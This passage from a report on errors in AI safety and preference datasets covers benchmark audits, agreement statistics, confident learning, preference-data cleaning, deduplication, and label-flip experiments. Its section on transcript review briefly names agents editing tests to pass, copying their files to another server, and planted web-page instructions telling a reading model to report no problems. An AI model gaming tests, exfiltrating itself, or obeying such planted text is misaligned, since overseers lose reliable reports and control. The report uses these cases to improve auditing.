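| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automatic filter | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

### What more money would change

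Neglect can't fully explain poor quality if benchmarks with this much expert attention have so many errors. Some of the work is hard. Few people can check a research-level mathematics problem, and a task taken from an open-source project was written for programmers who could ask one another what they meant. Safety tests are also difficult because people who fully understand an answer can still disagree about whether it is harmful.

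For the same reason, the percentages don't show whether safety tests are better or worse than these. An error in FrontierMath usually means a wrong answer or a badly posed problem, while a changed label in BeaverTails may reflect a different policy. The number of errors also doesn't show how much damage they did. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary based on Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. If so, someone who used the faulty version to choose between models would usually have chosen correctly. The false alarms in the jailbreak study did more harm because they made the least effective attack look like the best.

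Money did make a difference once people suspected errors. OpenAI could pay six engineers to examine each doubtful coding problem, and Epoch could correct 135 mathematics problems. The safety audits mostly relied on outsiders. *CourtGuard* and *A Coin Flip for Safety* produced their own corrected labels or a more reliable subset, but these don't help a researcher who downloads the original.

Paying for an audit doesn't guarantee a repair either. OpenAI abandoned both coding benchmarks. The person who audited all of SWE-bench Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had also stopped using the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

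Keeping test items private makes such copying harder, but fewer people can then find mistakes. All but 12 of FrontierMath's problems are private, though OpenAI has exclusive access to some of them, so most mathematicians couldn't have noticed that so many were wrong. SWE-bench Verified was public, so anyone could check it, but any developer could also train on it by accident. A safety benchmark's owner faces the same choice, and a private test needs a bigger budget for checking because users can't look for mistakes for free.

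Companies also find some errors sooner than others. A company whose model keeps failing a coding problem has good reason to check whether the problem is faulty. It has the same reason to complain when its model is wrongly rated harmful in a safety test, but much less when its model is wrongly rated safe. Errors that make a model look better than it is may therefore go unnoticed longest, and in a safety test these are the dangerous errors because they can hide harmful behavior.

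Checking is getting easier, however. OpenAI found that AI agents could identify most of the broken tasks its engineers had found, and it expects models to expose faults that once took too much work to look for. Until recently, the makers of an old safety benchmark could reasonably have said that they lacked the resources to recheck every item. If widely used safety tests still contain known errors once a recheck takes only a few days' work, neglect will be a much better explanation than it is now.

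## How data-quality tools find errors

Data-quality tools look for errors by comparing each label with something else, such as another person's label, a model's prediction or a similar item in the dataset, and flagging mismatches. They rely on comparison because they can't look up the correct label for a chatbot's answer. They miss an error if both sides of the comparison share it. This is a particular risk in alignment data, because annotators can pick up the same habits and a developer may use one language model to label the data and a closely related one to check it.

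### Agreement between annotators

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 chatbot answers. Both call 90 of the answers safe and two unsafe. They disagree about the other eight, and each annotator is alone in calling four of them unsafe. They therefore agree on 92% of the answers. But each used the label "safe" 94 times, and two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 89% of the time.

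Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for such luck:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two annotators' rates for each label and adding the results gives pₑ = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

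The statistician Kilem Gwet thought kappa's chance term, pₑ, was badly wrong for rare traits. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1, which uses kappa's formula with a different pₑ. With two labels, pₑ is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "safe" labels. Here pₑ is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

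Kappa and AC1 differ so much here because unsafe answers are rare. If two annotators each label 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe answers correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of answers regardless of how many are unsafe. But by Gwet's formulas, when the share of unsafe answers drops from 50% to 2%, kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.25, while AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89.

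Gwet reasoned that annotators can agree by chance only if at least one of them labels at random, and that random labelling would spread the labels evenly. So if nearly all the labels are "safe", few can have been random. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, even if some annotators label at random.

Bored annotators, though, click whichever answer is usually right rather than guessing at random. If one annotator in the example had called all 100 answers safe without reading them, agreement would have risen to 94% and AC1 to 0.94, while kappa would have fallen to zero. A low kappa can therefore be a useful warning. In the original example, the annotators agreed on only two of the ten answers that at least one of them called unsafe, and those ten matter most to someone training a content filter. Similarly, if 2% of answers are unsafe and each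 annotator is 95% accurate, only 28% of the answers each annotator marks as unsafe really are.

The same gap appeared when Chu and colleagues had two testers rate the installation guides of safety benchmarks. Kappa was 0.467 and AC1 was 0.902, and they described the AC1 as "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying such labels to AC1, because they were meant for kappa and the two scales aren't comparable. The two coefficients fit 21 guides that both testers approved, one that both faulted and two on which they disagreed, and these counts are more informative than either one. (Chu and colleagues count 22 joint approvals, but with two disagreements that would put kappa at zero or below.)

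irrCAC, a free package that Gwet wrote for the statistical language R, computes kappa, AC1 and several related measures. It works on any labels that fit in a table, including safety verdicts and choices between two answers. If software shows the two answers in random order, "first is better" and "second is better" will each be right about half the time, so kappa and AC1 should nearly agree on preference data. Neither measure can show who is right. Annotators who all prefer the more confident answer will get an excellent score for it.

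### When each item has only one label

Agreement statistics require at least two people to label the same item. A company that employs annotators can arrange this, and it can also mix in "golden questions" whose answers it already knows. Labels from chatbot users are harder to check. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better, but it can't choose their prompts or make them label the same pair twice.

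Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest having two different models write the two answers. Suppose careful readers would prefer model A's answer in a share μ of cases. A user with attentiveness η, a number from 0 to 1, then picks A's answer with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.7, a user who picks A's answer in 70% of many comparisons looks fully attentive, while one who picks it half the time looks like they are clicking at random. A user who picks it 60% of the time has an η of 0.5. The developer estimates η for each user and drops the labels of anyone below a chosen level.

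The estimate depends on knowing μ. A fully attentive user when μ is 0.6 would choose A's answers as often as a barely attentive user (η = 0.2) when μ is 1. Cai and Li would measure μ with a few tens of labels from engineers or language experts, but with 50 labels the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points when μ is 0.7. Unusual taste also looks the same as carelessness. Someone who reads both answers closely and prefers the weaker model's because they are shorter would get a low score, and their choices would not be counted.

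### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) compares each label with a model's prediction, so it needs only one label per item. The method first trains a classifier on the labelled data and records the probability the classifier gives each label for each item. The classifier must not have trained on the item it is predicting, because it might have memorised a wrong label. The researchers therefore divided their data into four parts, trained on three and predicted the fourth, and rotated the parts until every item had an out-of-sample prediction.

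The second step is to set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class among the items already labelled with it. Suppose the averages are 0.8 for "harmful" and 0.9 for "harmless". An answer labelled harmless counts as confidently harmful if its predicted probability of harm is 0.8 or more. An answer with a 0.6 probability of harm reaches neither threshold and is not counted. Separate thresholds help when a classifier is overconfident about one class, since a single cut-off would put too many items in that class. If an item reaches several thresholds, it goes to the class with the highest probability.

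The third step is to count the confident items in a matrix with a row for each existing label and a column for each predicted label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 answers, 400 labelled harmful and 600 labelled harmless.

| Existing label | Confidently harmful | Confidently harmless | All answers with this label | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 40 | 400 | 40/340 × 400 ≈ 47 |
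| Harmless | 30 | 450 | 600 | 30/480 × 600 ≈ 38 |

The counts cover only 820 answers, so the last step scales each row up to its full size, as shown in the last column. The estimates add up to about 85 errors, or 8.5% of the dataset. This assumes that the 180 uncounted answers have the same error rate as the others, but the classifier was least sure about those answers, so the true rate may well be higher.

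The method's default version flags the 70 answers in the off-diagonal cells, where the existing label and the confident prediction disagree. Other versions use the rescaled estimates to decide how many answers to remove from each class or cell, starting with those whose existing labels look least plausible.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, as long as the classifier's errors stay within certain limits. The proof assumes that every item has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the item's true class. This assumption allows for the researchers' observation that someone is more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but it also requires every leopard to be equally easy to mislabel. Safety data is unlikely to meet that condition, because people who label harmful messages probably miss veiled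 threats more often than open ones.

Some of the labels that confident learning flags aren't errors. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 missiles carried the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the problem is that the categories overlap. Safety datasets with overlapping labels such as "hateful" and "toxic" could produce the same result, and finding the overlap would be useful in itself. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs with a companion dataset that records how many people chose each label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 didn't match those that people recognised.

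Confident learning does worst on mistakes that every annotator makes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers contain sarcastic abuse and all the annotators read it as harmless. The classifier trained on those labels confidently predicts "harmless" for sarcastic abuse, so confident learning counts all 100 errors as correct labels. More data labelled the same way would only make the predictions more confident.

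### Who looks after the confident-learning package

Cleanlab, a free Python package, runs confident learning on predictions from any classifier. It handles text, images and numbers, and can work with labels from several annotators. Its nine listed tasks don't include preference pairs or transcripts of AI agents at work, though according to its documentation it can still help with other tasks. Users could turn preference pairs into an ordinary classification problem by shuffling the two answers in each pair and predicting whether the first or second is better. They would still have to supply a classifier that judges answers well, and supplying one is most of the work when the answers are long transcripts.

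The package's future depends on its new owner. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) announced in January that Handshake had bought the company behind the package. Handshake runs a career network and supplies AI laboratories with people to produce data. Northcutt promised that the package would stay open under a more permissive licence, but wrote that the team's "singular focus" would be leading Handshake's research into data for training frontier models. The security company Snyk's page on the package, *cleanlab*, lists at least six versions released between March and September 2024. Only three more came out before the sale, the last about two weeks before the announcement.

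A mature package doesn't need monthly releases, so this isn't proof of neglect. But Handshake profits from selling data to particular laboratories, and it can use new checking methods in that business without releasing them. The open package may keep working well for ordinary labels while improvements for alignment data stay inside the company.

### Tools made for preference pairs

Researchers have developed separate methods for finding errors in preference data. Yeh and Li (2025) collected 13 of these methods in *Clean First, Align Later* and released code for them all, mainly to compare how well models perform when trained on the cleaned data. The methods differ in what they compare each label with.

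In one method, a language model scores both answers, and the label is suspect if the answer the annotator rejected scores higher. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o and showed it the answers in random order, because language models can favour an answer based on its position.

Another method trains eight reward models on the dataset from different random starting points. For each pair of answers, it subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averages this gap across the models. If the chosen answer gets 0.4 and the rejected one 1.9, the gap is −1.5, and the label looks wrong. The method treats a fixed share of pairs, those with the lowest average gaps, as errors. Yeh and Li tried shares from 10% to 40%, so in a dataset with 2% wrong labels, the method would have flagged at least four good pairs for every bad one. All eight models also learn any habits that the annotators share.

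A third approach avoids that problem by using six publicly available outside reward models. A label is suspect if more than half of them, or under a stricter rule all six, score the rejected answer higher. If each model wrongly flagged 20% of correct labels and their errors were independent, all six would flag the same correct label only about once in 15,600 pairs. But if they had all learned the same mistake from similar training data, they could all flag the same 20%. How differently the models learned therefore matters more than how many there are.

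The remaining methods filter data without looking for wrong labels. One measures how much a prompt helps a language model predict the answer that follows it, and removes answers that the prompt makes harder to predict. This catches answers to the wrong question, but a fluent, relevant and dangerous answer would pass. Another gives each prompt topic tags and keeps the prompts with the most tags. A short, simple message from someone in distress would get few tags and be among the first removed.

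After a method flags a pair, the user can remove it or swap the label. Swapping makes sense if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but if the two answers were equally good, the new label is as arbitrary as the old one.

### Using a model as a second reader

A language model can also check labels against a written policy, as *CourtGuard* did when it examined BeaverTails and ToxicChat. The reviewer should give the model the policy and the item but hide the existing label, which might influence the model's verdict. The model returns a verdict and quotes the passage that supports it. People then examine the cases where the verdict and label differ, preferably before seeing the model's reasons.

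Reviewing only the labels that a checking model disagrees with takes little work, but nobody looks at the labels it agrees with. Suppose a language model labelled 1,000 answers and got 100 wrong, and the checking model catches 80% of ordinary mistakes. If the two models' errors are unrelated, about 20 wrong labels remain. But if 60 of the 100 come from a blind spot that both models share, such as failing to recognise bad financial advice given in a confident tone, the checker catches only 32 and leaves 68. Testing the checker on randomly flipped labels would still show a catch rate of about 80%, since most flipped labels have nothing to do with the blind spot.

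This is more likely when the models are related. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets that Yeh and Li cleaned, and GPT-4o is its successor from the same company. Using a checker from another developer may help, but only partly, since the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made the same mistakes. It would be better to have people also review a random sample of the agreements.

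Data-quality tools are most needed for transcripts, because an agent's log can run to hundreds of steps and few people will read thousands of logs. Docent, an open tool from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, lets researchers ask a language model questions about large collections of transcripts. A researcher might ask whether the agent ever edited a test to make its own code pass, and then check the steps the model cites. Docent is one of the few data-checking tools built for material alignment researchers work with.

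A model reading transcripts can miss a single revealing line in a long log, especially if the agent gave an innocent explanation. The log may also contain instructions from a web page telling any model that reads it to report no problems. Asking about edited tests won't reveal an agent that copied its own files to another server, so people still have to read some transcripts with no particular question in mind.

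### Duplicates and leaked test items

To find exact copies, a program strips out differences in capital letters and spacing, computes a short fingerprint of each text and looks for matching fingerprints. Near-copies are harder to find. The usual approach divides each text into overlapping runs of words and calculates what share of all the runs appear in both texts.

The questions "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi" and "How can I get into my neighbour's wifi" each contain six runs of three consecutive words. They share four runs and have eight different runs between them, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5.

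Comparing every pair of texts in this way would take far too long, since a million texts make about 500 billion pairs. A technique called MinHash instead gives each text a list of numbers, arranged so that the chance of two texts having the same number in a given position equals their similarity. If the list has 100 numbers in 20 groups of five, the program compares two texts only when all five numbers match in at least one group. For texts with similarity *s*, the chance of that is

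1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

The chance of flagging a pair is over 99.9% at a similarity of 0.8, but only 47% at 0.5. The method would miss the two wifi questions more than half the time, although they differ by one word. Settings that suit long web pages can therefore miss many near-copies among short safety prompts. A researcher can lower the similarity threshold, but this produces more false matches.

Comparing texts by meaning catches paraphrases and translations. Onuoha and colleagues found the same material under different dataset names, which suggests that these are worth looking for. Such methods convert each text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for lists that are close together. However, the lists for "Is it safe to mix these?" and "Is it unsafe to mix these?" may also be very close, even though the two questions have opposite answers.

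Some datasets contain near-copies on purpose. Bias tests built from templates, such as HolisticBias, change only the group that a sentence mentions, so an automatic clean-up could delete the comparisons the test depends on. Agent transcripts can also be mistaken for near-copies because they share instructions. If two logs start with the same 2,000 words of instructions and then have 500 different words each, their similarity is about 0.67, even if one agent behaved well and the other cheated.

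It is safer to split preference data by prompt than at random. A dataset may contain several pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a random split can put some of them in the training data and others in the test data.

Similar code can find contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words from the test, for instance 13 in a row. DataTrove, a free text-processing library from Hugging Face, can do both this and MinHash matching. It accepts any text, including prompts and transcripts, but has no special way to handle template items or shared instructions. A 13-word rule would never catch an eight-word prompt.

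The bigger limit is that only the developer can search a private model's training data. Outsiders have to look for indirect signs, such as a model completing a test item from its first few words or reproducing details that the question didn't give, as Gemini 3 Flash did with a coding problem. A model can benefit from seeing a test without being able to recite it, so finding no such signs doesn't mean the test was absent from its training data. Leaks from one public dataset into another are easier to check for, since anyone can search both. These checks are worth running on safety data because many newer datasets reuse material from older ones.

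### Written records of how a dataset came about

Some faults can't be detected from the data alone. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. It would answer standard questions about why people made the dataset, where the material came from, who labelled it, what uses it suits and who will maintain it.

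The industry group MLCommons maintains Croissant, an open, machine-readable format for describing datasets. The basic format covers details such as files, columns and licences, and an extension adds fields for how people annotated the data and who the annotators were. Croissant can describe preference datasets as easily as tabular ones.

Software can check that someone has filled in a field but not that the entry is true. A correctly formatted Croissant file would still have contained the false claims of native writing that Onuoha and colleagues found. Dataset makers may also leave out known faults if reviewers treat them the way Zamir described to Orr and Crawford.

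Alignment datasets need some details that an ordinary dataset may not. Users of preference pairs should know which model wrote the answers, which version of the labelling policy applied and how each annotator voted. In an agent transcript, deleting a file may be sabotage or a correct response, depending on the agent's tools and instructions. Dataset makers can record these details in free text, but a program can't easily compare or check them unless makers agree on a common format.

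### Checking a random sample by hand

A manual audit is the simplest way to estimate how many labels are wrong. The number of random items it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin either way, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For an error rate of about 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this comes to 385 items.

Once a dataset is large, its size hardly affects how many items need to be checked. A million pairs require the same 385, while a dataset of 1,000 requires about 278. At five minutes each, checking 385 items takes one person about 32 hours. At half an hour each, reading 385 agent transcripts would take more than 190 hours, so a research group might have to accept a wider margin of error.

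To estimate a dataset's error rate, the sample has to be random. Checking only suspicious items, as OpenAI did with 138 coding problems, finds more errors per hour but can't give a rate for the whole dataset. Even a random sample can be too small for rare harms. If 2% of answers are labeled "harmful", a sample of 385 will include about eight of them, which isn't enough to estimate that label's error rate. It therefore makes sense to draw a separate random sample from each label.

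A manual audit measures errors but removes few of them. In a dataset of 100,000 items with 10,000 wrong labels, it would find about 39. Combining the audit with confident learning works better. In the earlier example, reviewers could check all 70 flagged answers and a random sample of the other 930 to learn how often the flags were right and estimate how many errors they missed.

The margin of 3 points covers only random sampling error. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the auditors misjudge 5% of items in each direction. They will report about 14% on average, because the correct labels they wrongly flag outnumber the errors they miss. A larger sample won't bring the figure closer to 10%. If the auditors come from the same background as the original annotators, they may also make the same errors, which would make the estimate too low.

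Engineers and subject experts can use Argilla, a free program, to build and review datasets and to rank a model's answers. Its original developers have moved on to other projects. They promise to fix bugs but not to add features, and have asked for volunteers to take over. Argilla and Cleanlab, two of the better-known general data tools, have therefore lost some or all of their developers' attention. This is some evidence against the prediction that commercial demand would keep general tools well maintained, although both still work.

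### Labels with no single right answer

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error. Yeh and Li, for example, define a bad preference label as one that marks the worse answer as better, which presumes that one answer is worse. But two thoughtful people can disagree about whether a joke about a politician is offensive, or whether a blunt answer is more helpful than a gentle one.

Suppose ten people label a message. Two recognise a phrase as a slur because they speak the dialect it comes from, and the other eight call the message harmless. Majority voting makes "harmless" the official label. If this happens repeatedly, a program that scores annotators by how well they match the consensus will rank the two best-informed people last. Dropping their labels would raise the agreement score but make the dataset worse.

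A better labeling policy can settle some disagreements between annotators. If the policy states whether insults to public figures count as harm, annotators no longer have to guess. Since the correct label depends on the policy, the dataset should include it.

Where people differ in their values, keeping every vote is more informative than reducing the votes to a single label. The reward model described earlier can train on votes directly. If three annotators prefer answer A and two prefer B, its loss is smallest when it gives A a 60% chance of being preferred, a score gap of about 0.41. Training on a single label for A would keep widening the gap, as though nobody had preferred B. Keeping the votes takes almost no extra work if several people have already labelled each pair, but the votes don't show whether the two dissenters were careless, mistaken or right.

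### Which needs the general tools meet

| Task | Open tool | Maintainer | Use with alignment data | Main errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring agreement | irrCAC | Gwet | Safety verdicts and preference choices | Mistakes that all annotators share |
| Finding wrong labels | Cleanlab | Handshake, since January 2026 | Labelled answers; pairs and transcripts need adapting | Mistakes the classifier has learned |
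| Cleaning preference pairs | The 13 methods from Yeh and Li | A university research group | Built for preference pairs | Mistakes the judge or reward models share |
| Reading transcripts | Docent | Transluce | Built for agent transcripts | Behaviour nobody thought to ask about |
| Finding duplicates and leaks | DataTrove | Hugging Face | Any text, but weak on short prompts | Paraphrases, and leaks into private training data |
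| Describing a dataset | Croissant | MLCommons | Any dataset, with no common form for policies or agent set-ups | False or missing statements |
| Reviewing by hand | Argilla | Original authors, for bug fixes only | Answers and rankings | Mistakes the reviewers share |

With existing free, general-purpose tools, a group that has a set of labelled answers can measure agreement between labellers, find many accidental errors, remove duplicates and publish a readable description of the data without writing much code. A lack of tools therefore doesn't explain why a safety dataset would still contain thousands of exact duplicates or obvious misclicks.

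Tool support is weaker for preference pairs and transcripts. Methods for checking preference pairs exist mostly as research code, which may stop working when the libraries it relies on change. Tools that read transcripts depend on language models, and users must first test how accurately those models detect each kind of misbehaviour they want to find.

Alignment researchers worry most about errors that both people and models find convincing. Another comparison between similar judges won't expose these errors, so finding them requires an independent source of truth. In mathematics, that might be a proof. In the auditing experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, it was a fault that the researchers had planted themselves. For medical or financial advice, it could be a dataset of a few hundred cases that specialists had worked through slowly, with written reasons. Any group could use the dataset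 to test its annotators and checking models, though part of it would have to stay private.

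## Controlled experiments: what wrong labels do and how much cleaning repairs

Finding wrong labels takes work, so it matters how much damage they do. If the errors are random, arithmetic gives much of the answer.

Suppose a safety test asks models to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and a random share *e* of its labels are wrong. A model earns a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong. If its true accuracy is *a*, its score is therefore

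a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the measured accuracy gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, models that are really 90% and 80% accurate score 82% and 74%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 8. Chance variation in the scores doesn't shrink with the gap, so a tester needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many items to see the lead equally clearly. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong and about six times as many at 30%.

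Labeling errors that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test of 1,000 answers has 60 wrong labels, all of which call dangerous financial advice harmless. Model A judges 900 answers correctly, including those 60, so it scores 84%. Model B judges 860 correctly but also calls those 60 harmless, so the wrong labels raise its score to 92%. If the 60 errors had been random, A would still have led by about 3.5 points.

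Wrong labels also weaken the preferences that a reward model learns. In the Bradley–Terry model, which turns score gaps into preference probabilities, a probability P corresponds to a gap of ln(P/(1 − P)). If 90% of careful readers prefer answer A, the gap is 2.20. Flipping 20% of their labels at random reduces A's share to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% and the fitted gap to 1.05.

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most when preferences are strong. An answer that 99% of readers prefer should score 4.60 above the alternative, but flipping 20% of the labels cuts that gap to 1.35. A reward model trained on these labels would barely distinguish an answer that almost everyone finds unacceptable from one that most people merely dislike. This could matter when training involves weighing serious harm against a small gain in helpfulness.

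A shared habit is worse. Suppose the 90% who should prefer the correct answer instead pick a confident wrong one 80% of the time, while the other 10% pick the wrong one anyway. The correct answer then wins 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time, and the fitted gap is −1.52. If such pairs make up 5% of the dataset and all other labels are correct, the overall error rate is only about 4%.

### How noisy are public preference datasets?

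*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab, the confident learning package, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
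| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is the collection of preference pairs that Anthropic released in 2022. The 38.97% may reflect the method as much as the labels, and is not an error rate. The figure of 321,600 is exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, so Pan and colleagues seem to have treated each answer as a separate item, labelled as chosen or rejected.

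A good answer can lose to a better one, though. Suppose answer quality is uniformly distributed, the two answers in each pair are drawn independently, and the better one always wins, so every label is correct. A perfect judge of quality who saw one answer at a time would still mispredict about a quarter of the labels, and confident learning, which counts only confident disagreements, would flag about 11% as errors.

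Real pairs are harder to judge this way because both answers respond to the same prompt and may be almost equally good. If a classifier did no better than guessing, the method would flag about half the labels in a dataset with equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers. The share flagged in SHP, which also records comparisons, is close to half. The paper doesn't describe the classifier, so readers can't tell how well it predicted.

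The three datasets with low figures rate each answer on a scale, and such ratings are easier to predict. But a predictable label can still be wrong, and the method would miss any consistent bias in GPT-4's labels for UltraFeedback.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of 25–30% noise in HH-RLHF. That estimate came from reward models trained on the pairs, which sometimes scored the rejected answer higher, so it too measures disagreement with a model.

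A label can be correct even if a second annotator disagrees with it. If two annotators are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they disagree on about 26% of pairs, although only 15% of the original labels are wrong. When two answers are so close that careful readers split 70 to 30, two such readers disagree 42% of the time without either being mistaken.

### Flipping labels on purpose

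Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by starting with labels they trust, flipping a known share and measuring the effect. Im and Li did this with short statements that a language model learns to accept or reject as its own view. One set was about making acausal trades (deals with agents the model can't communicate with), and the other was about wanting to remove safety precautions. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, tried three training algorithms and averaged ten runs for each setting.

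Accuracy on acausal trades held up until a large share of the labels was wrong, but accuracy on safety precautions fell sooner. Im and Li attribute the difference to how far apart, on average, the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement are within each topic. In the 8-billion-parameter base model, the distance was about 18 for acausal trades and 5 for safety precautions. An instruction-tuned version separated the statements more widely and tolerated more wrong labels, and the opposite was true of the smaller model. Wrong labels did more harm on the topic closer to safety, but two topics are too few to establish a pattern.

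In their theory, the amount of data needed to withstand random flips grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as for tests. A developer would need about 2.8 times as many pairs with 20% flips as with clean labels, and 25 times as many with 40% flips.

By this rule, buying more labels can be cheaper than checking them. Suppose each annotator is wrong 20% of the time at random. If three people label every pair and the developer takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 10%. The developer still needs about 1.6 times as many pairs as it would with error-free labels, and it pays for three labels on each pair, so it buys 4.8 labels for every error-free label it would have needed. With one label per pair, it buys only 2.8. A laboratory that accepts noisy preference data may therefore be spending sensibly, provided the mistakes are random and new prompts and answers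 cost little.

### Can a better algorithm replace better labels?

Noise-tolerant training changes how the model learns from the dataset without changing the dataset. SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, matches labels with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. It penalizes a match more when the answers differ in meaning or the label and prediction disagree. It can leave a set share of labels unmatched, so it ignores those that fit worst with the predictions for similar answers.

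To test it, they flipped labels in three datasets and trained small networks to recover the original labels. The networks took as input an existing reward model's numerical representations of the text. The scores below are R² on unaltered test labels, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, 20% flipped | SelectiveRM, 20% flipped | SelectiveRM, 5% flipped |
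|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.308 | 0.376 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.461 | 0.474 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.772 | 0.791 |

Changing the algorithm helped more than then reducing the flipped labels from 20% to 5%. Existing noise-tolerant methods already achieved most of the gain, with the best of them scoring 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752 at 20% flips. Changing the algorithm also helped more than using a bigger model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary training scored 0.686 with representations from a 72-billion-parameter model, while SelectiveRM scored 0.735 with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

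This doesn't establish that a good algorithm can replace good labels. The paper gives no result for ordinary training on the unflipped data, which might have done just as well. SelectiveRM also requires an estimate of how many labels to ignore, which Pan and colleagues got from Cleanlab. On HH-RLHF, the same procedure would ignore 39% of the labels, many of them probably correct.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) presents a method for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. During training, the method measures how strongly the model has come to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, compared with a running average for other pairs. It then splits the pair's influence between three possibilities: the label is right, the label is backwards, or the answers are too close to call.

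With neutral settings, the method gives a pair two standard deviations below the average about a 96% weight on the label being backwards, so the model trains mostly on the reversed label. For an exactly average pair, the method puts a third of the weight on each possibility and falls back on ordinary DPO.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other noise-tolerant methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They flipped labels in UltraFeedback, trained a model with each method, and used a reward model to compare each one with a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. A win rate of 50% means the two did equally well.

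| Method | Win rate, no added flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 58.8% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| RE-PO | 61.3% | 48.1% | 38.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 53.1% | 46.3% | 33.8% |
| γ-PO | 52.5% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| rDPO | 54.4% | 46.9% | 26.9% |

Four of the six methods did badly with 30% of the labels flipped, even though they were designed for unreliable labels. The test has only 80 questions and each figure comes from one training run, so the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO at 30% could be luck, but rDPO's fall of 27 points is unlikely to be. The comparison also omits ordinary DPO on flipped labels, so it can't show how much damage any of the methods prevented.

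A method that works well with randomly flipped labels may do poorly in other conditions. Cho and colleagues also tried 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, some with clean data and some with noisy. ROPO won only 46.7% of comparisons on average and 12.7% in its worst case. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, with a worst case of 41.2%. A developer who chose ROPO for its resistance to flips could have got a worse model than ordinary DPO would have produced.

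PLC-DPO also uses what the model has learned from the labels so far to judge whether each label is correct. When 20% of labels were wrong and the method compared a flipped pair with an untouched one, it rated the flipped pair as more likely to be mislabeled about 73% of the time. If annotators share a mistake, the model may learn it early, and the method may then rate the wrong labels as correct.

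### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

Yeh and Li tested whether cleaning real datasets before training produces better models. They used the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, about 73,000 in PKU-SafeRLHF, 55,000 in UltraFeedback and 8,700 in HelpSteer2, a human-labelled set from Nvidia. For the main comparison, they trained Llama 3 8B on each original dataset and on 13 cleaned versions. They first trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

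The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained models' answers. The scores have no natural unit, so they can only be compared within a column. The last three methods use a measure of how much the prompt helps a language model predict an answer.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
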